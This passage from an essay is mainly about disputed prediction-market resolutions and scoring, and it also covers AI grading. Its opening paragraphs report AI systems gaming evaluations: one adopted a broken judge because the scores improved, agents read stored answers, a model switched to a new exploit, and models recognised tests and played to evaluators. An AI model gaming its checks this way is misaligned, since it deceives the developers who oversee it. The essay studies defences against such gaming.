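The same system once replaced a judge's entire marking guide with a meaningless placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because most of the reference scores were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken version.

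Wahi lets fixed rules overrule the AI judge. A program first checks each proposed change for mechanical faults, and if it finds one, the judge's approval doesn't count. The system keeps a change only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall. It also hides some test cases from the models that propose and review changes, and raises a warning if scores rise only on the visible cases. Wahi also plants cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score indicates cheating. In an earlier setup, agents had scored 100% by reading stored answers, though their true pass rate was 68%.

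This is one engineer's account of ten test suites, the largest with 100 cases, and it includes no controlled comparison with a system that lacked these safeguards. Lyu and colleagues ran a controlled test of a simpler rule that automatically rejected one known exploit. In the two runs where they blocked the exploit that had originally spread first, the model found another after a delay of only 10 to 20 steps out of 300.

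Broader rules, such as requiring a complete solution with a final answer, would block many exploits. They work well for mathematics and code, but it is hard to write a rule that distinguishes a thoughtful essay from an empty one. More capable models could also recognise a planted test case and deliberately fail it. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted.

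## Ambiguous questions and late evidence

An authority can lack a clear answer when a ruling is due, even if nobody bribes it, threatens it or trains a model against it. People may disagree about what happened, what the question's words mean, or whether to count evidence that arrived after the deadline.

Traders had bet more than $115 million on Polymarket's contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by February 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). By March 3, Polymarket still hadn't paid either side because traders were arguing over the timeline of the attack. This was a dispute about facts, so better evidence about the time of death could settle it.

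More evidence rarely settles a dispute about what a question means. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a contract on whether Polymarket's US platform would launch by the end of 2025. In November, the company opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders knew this had happened but disagreed about whether it made the platform "live".

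### The Zelensky suit market

In February 2025, a reporter at the White House asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, why he wasn't wearing a suit. Zelensky, known for his military-style clothes, replied that he would wear one after the war. PolymarketGuide's *Market Overview* points out that the Ukrainian word he used can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit.

Polymarket later opened a contract on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. Under the rules, which Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces, Yes would win if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between May 22 and June 30. The rules didn't define a suit. They named a consensus of credible reporting as the source for resolving the contract.

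On June 24, Zelensky went to a NATO event in a black jacket and trousers. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* reports that both pieces appeared to be cut from the same fabric, in a less traditional shape than a classic Western suit, and that the BBC called the outfit a "black suit". According to Wen, Zhou and Huang, some traders denied that it was a matching set and objected that he wore no tie.

The argument for Yes is that the contract named the press as its source, so if the press agreed that Zelensky had worn a suit, a voter's own opinion of the outfit was irrelevant. Supporters of No could point out that UMA's voters had decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. They could also appeal to what PolymarketGuide calls the spirit of the market, meaning how a reasonable participant would have understood it at launch. Its example is a market on whether somebody ate a sandwich, which most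 people would take to exclude hot dogs even though some definitions include them. The contract followed a public argument about Zelensky's refusal to dress like other presidents, so many traders probably had a conventional business suit in mind.

One user proposed Yes on July 1, and another disputed it. In the vote that followed, 93.25% chose No, 5.44% Yes, 1.30% "not yet" and 0.02% an even split, according to PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market resolved No on July 8, after $242 million in trading.

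The ruling followed precedent, but according to PolymarketGuide's archive, precedents should supplement a contract's written rules, not override them. It is less clear whether the press had reached a consensus. One angry trader claimed that countless articles supported Yes. But a reporter who writes "suit" in a headline about a summit has probably not considered whether the jacket meets a definition with millions of dollars at stake.

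The tiny vote for a split doesn't prove the question was clear. UMA penalises voters on the losing side, so someone who thought the question was a toss-up had reason to choose the answer they expected others to choose.

Polymarket wrote a later contract more carefully. According to Struct, it required a "Western-style suit and tie", worn in Trump's physical presence.

### The Iran peace market

Longer rules don't always prevent disputes over wording. Polymarket ran a series of contracts with different deadlines on whether the US and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal". Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* reproduces the definition. The agreement had to indicate explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", and "explicitly temporary" agreements didn't count. Both countries also had to sign or formally adopt the deal, or both governments had to publicly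 confirm that they had definitively reached it.

The largest dispute was over the June 15 deadline. On June 14, Trump wrote that the deal was "now complete". Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the countries had finalised a memorandum of understanding, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The formal signing took place on June 17.

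Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* quotes the two passages that caused the dispute. The memorandum declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" and committed both countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days.

Supporters of Yes could match the first passage to the contract almost word for word. They read the 60-day limit as applying to the talks, not to the end of the fighting. Supporters of No replied that a document promising a final agreement can't itself be final, and that it left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions unresolved. Trump gave them more support on June 17, when he told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". But he said this after the deadline, and a threat to break an agreement doesn't make its terms temporary.

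A separate objection applied only to the June 15 contract. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, argues in Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* that nobody had signed anything by then. According to Ynet, the rules required a signature or official confirmation of one. Under the looser text that Accrue reproduces, public confirmation that the agreement was "definitively established" was enough. Aganihu also says that the US never issued such a confirmation and that Iran backtracked before the deadline. If he is right about Iran, the June 15 contract should have resolved No, even if contracts with later deadlines deserved a Yes.

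UMA's voters chose Yes, and Polymarket paid out accordingly. By then, trading had reached $177 million on the June 15 contract and $479 million across all the deadlines. According to Aganihu's analysis, 565 people voted, and the seven largest voters, who all chose Yes, held 50.3% of the votes. He also linked bets on Yes to at least three of the wallets that had voted for it.

The voting figures don't establish Ynet's conclusion that seven people effectively decided the result. The top seven wallets had about half of the votes, so they couldn't have met UMA's 65% requirement alone. The Block reported during the vote that more than 99% of the voting power had backed Yes. If the final share was similar, at least 98% of the votes outside the top seven were also for Yes, though those voters may have been following the large holders.

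Ynet also treats later attacks as evidence that the ruling was wrong. The attacks show that the peace didn't last, but the contract was about what the two countries had agreed, and countries can break a permanent agreement.

### The Strategy bitcoin market

Strategy, the company formerly called MicroStrategy, sold 32 bitcoins by the May 31, 2026 deadline in Polymarket's contract, but its official filing about the sale didn't come out until June 1. Nobody disputed that the sale happened or had much difficulty with the contract's wording.

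Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by December 31, 2026?* reproduces the rule for the series. A contract resolves Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the title. The primary source is information from the company and blockchain data, and the rule sets no deadline for that information to appear.

The filing pushed the price of Yes from 10 cents to about 80, according to Galaxy (2026), a financial firm. One trader bought roughly 700,000 Yes shares at about 76 cents each, believing the profit was certain. At 1 p.m., Polymarket added a note: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Yes fell below 1 cent within seconds, so the trader's shares, which had cost about $530,000, were worth less than $7,000. After two disputes and a UMA vote, the market resolved No.

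Some token holders defended the ruling by arguing that the announcement came after the deadline, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*. Galaxy acknowledges a good-faith version of this argument, that a market can't resolve on information that didn't exist at its cutoff. Without some limit, a contract might have to stay open for months in case a company eventually disclosed an old sale.

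But the contract set a deadline only for the sale, not for the news of it. Polymarket had already set both in its suit contract, which required images "taken and released within this market's timeframe". PolymarketGuide's archive also distinguishes the deadline for an event from the deadline for the data, and allows later confirmation within a defined grace period. The Strategy contract defined no grace period, which gives some support to resolving the market No, but a one-day delay is short.

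The evidence therefore favours Yes, and the ruling was probably a false rejection. Galaxy reached the same conclusion, though it held Yes shares. Galaxy also argues that UMA's voters treat Polymarket's notes as binding and have never overturned one. That goes too far, because the voters ignored Polymarket's position in the 2025 Ukraine minerals market. But the notes clearly matter, since one moved a price by almost 80 cents.

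Contracts in the same series with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 resolved Yes without a dispute, which confirms that everyone accepted that there was a sale. Their resolutions don't show which reading of the May contract was right, because both the sale and the filing came before the later deadlines.

### Five remedies

An adjudicator without a clear answer can wait, annul the question, split the payout, apply the rules literally or follow their evident purpose.

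| Remedy | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Somebody will soon publish the missing fact | Winners' money stays locked up, and the fact may never appear |
| Annul | No answer is defensible | Traders with related bets elsewhere lose their protection |
| Split the payout | Both answers have about equal support | Holders of nearly worthless shares gain by creating doubt |
| Follow the letter | The wording plainly covers the case | Somebody wins through a loophole |
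| Follow the purpose | Nearly everyone understood the question the same way | The adjudicator's guess about intentions replaces the rules |

Waiting helps with disputes about facts and with most late evidence, but it can't settle disputes about definitions, such as what counts as a suit. At 5% interest, a one-week grace period for the Strategy filing would have cost winners about a tenth of a cent per dollar.

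Annulment is hard to carry out on an exchange, even though it looks neutral. Suppose one person buys a Yes share for 20 cents, another buys the matching No share for 80 cents, and the first buyer then sells the Yes share to a third person for 70 cents. The exchange holds $1. Refunding both current holders what they paid would take $1.50, so the exchange must either recover 50 cents from the first buyer, who has already left the market, or pay it itself.

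Kalshi avoided this in the Cardi B market by settling at the last price. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes the payouts as essentially refunds, but someone who bought Yes at 60 cents received only 26. A last-price rule also needs a clear time for taking the price, which Kalshi lacked in the Khamenei market.

*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* points out that full refunds can also hurt traders who profit from price differences between platforms and help keep prices accurate. Suppose Yes costs 70 cents on one platform and 80 on another. A trader can buy Yes on the first and No on the second for a total of 90 cents, and collect $1 if both platforms give the same ruling. If the first platform annuls its question and the second resolves Yes, the trader gets back only 70 cents. If the platforms give opposite rulings,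 as they did on Venezuela's election, the trader could lose all 90 cents.

A split payout limits the largest losses but gives some traders a reason to make the facts seem unclear. Yes shares in the suit market never traded above 20 cents in the final days, so an even split would have more than doubled their value. A trader holding shares like that could get this payout by persuading people that the answer was unclear, without having to persuade them that it was Yes.

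An adjudicator faces a hard choice when the letter and purpose of a question conflict. In the Iran market, the memorandum's wording supported Yes, but many people who bet on "permanent peace" presumably wanted to predict more than a document that left the main issues to later talks. In the Strategy market, letter and purpose agreed, because people were betting on whether the company would sell, and it did. An adjudicator needs a much better reason to depart from both than to choose between them when they conflict.

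Platforms can announce their choice of remedy before trading starts. Galaxy proposes labelling each contract as based on either the event or its confirmation, and forbidding later notes from changing the label. One commenter on the Venezuela essay suggested that platforms also publish each ruling on a hard case as a precedent. This helps only if traders read the precedents, and Galaxy argues that most have never seen Polymarket's.

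Better drafting would help in some fields more than others. Another commenter guessed in 2024 that about a third of AI-related questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold were significantly ambiguous. Many questions about AI benchmarks didn't specify whether a model could search the web, or whether it could generate several answers and submit the most common one. But drafting has limits, since Wen, Zhou and Huang's models couldn't reliably predict disputes from a contract's wording.

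### What unclear answers do to scores

A forecasting platform has to turn an unclear ruling into a number. These are the Brier scores, or squared errors, for three forecasts:

| Forecast | Resolves yes | Resolves no | Split answer of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The split answer gives a perfect score to a forecaster who said 0.5, even if they said it because they knew nothing about the subject. It also encourages other forecasters to move their forecasts towards 0.5. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a split, and an 80% chance of Yes if there is no split, the forecast with the best expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74.

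A platform could instead score the question once as Yes and once as No, and average the results. The forecast of 0.8 would then score (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. Every forecast's score is exactly 0.25 higher than it would be with 0.5 as the outcome, so forecasters' ranking on the question stays the same, but the platform's published average looks worse. A reader comparing two platforms needs to know how each treats split answers.

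Annulling questions can make a platform look even more accurate than it is. Suppose a platform has 100 questions. Its forecasts score an average of 0.10 on the 90 with clear answers, and would average 0.30 on the 10 difficult ones if an expert panel ruled on them, for an overall average of 0.12. If the platform annuls the 10 difficult questions instead, its average improves to 0.10, even though the forecasts are the same.

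Surprising events are more likely to fall outside a question's wording, because question writers plan for the outcomes they expect. Forecasters are also more likely to have been wrong about these events, so annulling the affected questions removes some of the platform's worst forecasts from its record. A platform can show how much this matters by publishing how many questions it annulled and what its average score would have been if each had resolved the less favourable way.

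### How delay changes prices

Delay matters much more over years than over days. At 5% annual interest, a guaranteed $1 in two years is worth 1/1.05², or about $0.91, today. A trader who is sure that Yes will win therefore has no reason to pay more than 91 cents for it, and reading that price as a probability gives 91% for an event that is certain.

For unlikely events, the price is too high instead. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening and Yes trades at 10 cents. A No share then costs 90 cents. It has a 98% chance of paying $1 in two years, so it is worth about 89 cents today. Buying it loses money on average once the two-year wait is counted, so the price of Yes can stay at five times the event's true probability.

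An exchange can reduce both errors by paying interest on money locked up in open contracts. Platforms that award points instead of money avoid the problem, although their users may still lose interest in a question that won't resolve for years.

At the same interest rate, the delay from a four-day vote lowers the value of a guaranteed $1 by only about a twentieth of a cent. If Yes trades at 80 cents during the vote, almost all of the 20-cent discount reflects doubt about the event or the ruling.

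### Counting only the questions that resolve early

Researchers who want to test a forecaster quickly may use only questions that already have answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this can reveal the answers. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve Yes as soon as it happens, but usually can't resolve No until 2030 is over.

Suppose researchers write 100 such questions in 2026. The event will eventually happen in 40 of them, and in 10 it happens within a year. If the researchers run their test after that year, they have 10 answers, all of them Yes:

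| Forecaster | Brier score on the 10 early answers | Brier score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 100% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always says 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The early test ranks the forecasters in the wrong order. Developers who trained a model on the early answers would also reward it for predicting that things happen soon, so it could learn to exploit the pattern. For questions about whether something will stay the same, such as whether a leader will remain in office until 2030, the bias is towards No.

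Researchers can avoid this by selecting questions based on their deadlines. A test in 2027 could include every question with a 2026 deadline, whether it resolved early or at the deadline, and exclude every question with a later deadline.

Disputes can cause a similar bias, since the hardest ones may take longest to settle. When Wen, Zhou and Huang collected their data in October 2025, they found 558 disputed events but could use only the 259 that had a final resolution. The models might have agreed with UMA less often on the rest.

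### Official figures that change

An agency can revise even a clear official number after it has been used to resolve a question. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June 2025, then cut the figure to 14,000 the following month. A contract on whether employers had added more than 100,000 jobs should resolve Yes on the first figure and No on the second.

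When a contract doesn't specify which version of the data counts, UMA's voters generally prefer the final one, according to PolymarketGuide's archive. This works for car races, where officials may apply penalties within hours, and for daily temperatures, where voters wait for the first reading of the next day. Employment figures are harder because the Bureau revises them for two months and then again in an annual review. A contract that waited for the last revision could stay open for more than a year.

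Neither version is always the right one. Investors and politicians react to the first figure, while later figures usually draw on more complete data and are better estimates of what happened. A question writer can avoid the dispute by naming a particular release, such as the Bureau's first report.

Sometimes an authority reports an event so late that a contract has to depend on the announcement instead of the event itself. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. Polymarket avoided a long wait by basing its 2025 US recession contract on whether the Bureau would announce a recession that year. A recession that began in 2025 but wasn't announced until 2026 would have counted as No. The archive describes a similar rule for US executive orders. If an order doesn't appear in the Federal Register, the government's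 official journal, by noon the next day, the market resolves No even if the president signed it.

Revisions can also distort scores when researchers test AI forecasters on past events. Old employment data downloaded today contains the revised numbers. A model that correctly predicted the first report could therefore score badly, and one whose training data included the revised figure could score undeservedly well.

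### Fast grades or slow outcomes for AI

Developers face the same choice when they grade an AI model's work. They can have an AI judge decide within seconds whether a change to a program looks correct, or they can wait three months and record whether the program failed. Waiting can reveal faults that appear only in use, which Wahi's judge tended to overlook. It also makes it harder for the model to get a good grade through tidy code and a confident explanation.

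One example of delayed labels comes from FutureSearch, which generated forecasting questions in autumn 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. A judge could grade only how sensible a model's forecast sounded until the events had happened and the researchers could measure its accuracy.

A sound change to a program may fail because somebody later altered another part of the program, so one bad outcome is weak evidence of bad work. Changes that the judge rejects never go into use, so outcomes can't reveal which rejections were mistaken. Early counts also understate failures. If 50 of 1,000 changes will eventually cause a failure, and half of those failures appear in the first month, a developer who counts every other change as a success at the end of that month will measure a failure rate of 2.5% instead of 5%.

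Most training runs can't wait three months for each reward. A developer can train on fast grades and use slow labels to check the judge, by following a random sample of accepted work and measuring how much of it failed. The results may arrive after the model has changed, so they are more useful for finding the judge's lasting weaknesses than for correcting the current run.

The judge still needs a rule for answers it can't settle, and giving them half marks is risky. Suppose a judge rejects seven of a model's eight answers and gives the eighth half a mark because it can't tell whether the answer is right. GRPO, the training method described earlier, scales advantages to the spread of grades in the group, so the unclear answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if it had received full marks. On hard problems, the model would learn to write answers that nobody can check. Leaving unclear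 answers out of the calculation avoids this reward, but the developer then has to track how many the judge leaves out, because a model that produces more of them could otherwise appear to be improving.

For the most serious risks, a developer can't wait for the outcome, because the event that showed a model was unsafe to release would be the disaster itself. Evaluators must judge from earlier, weaker evidence, and they can test their judgment only on smaller failures whose outcomes are known in time.
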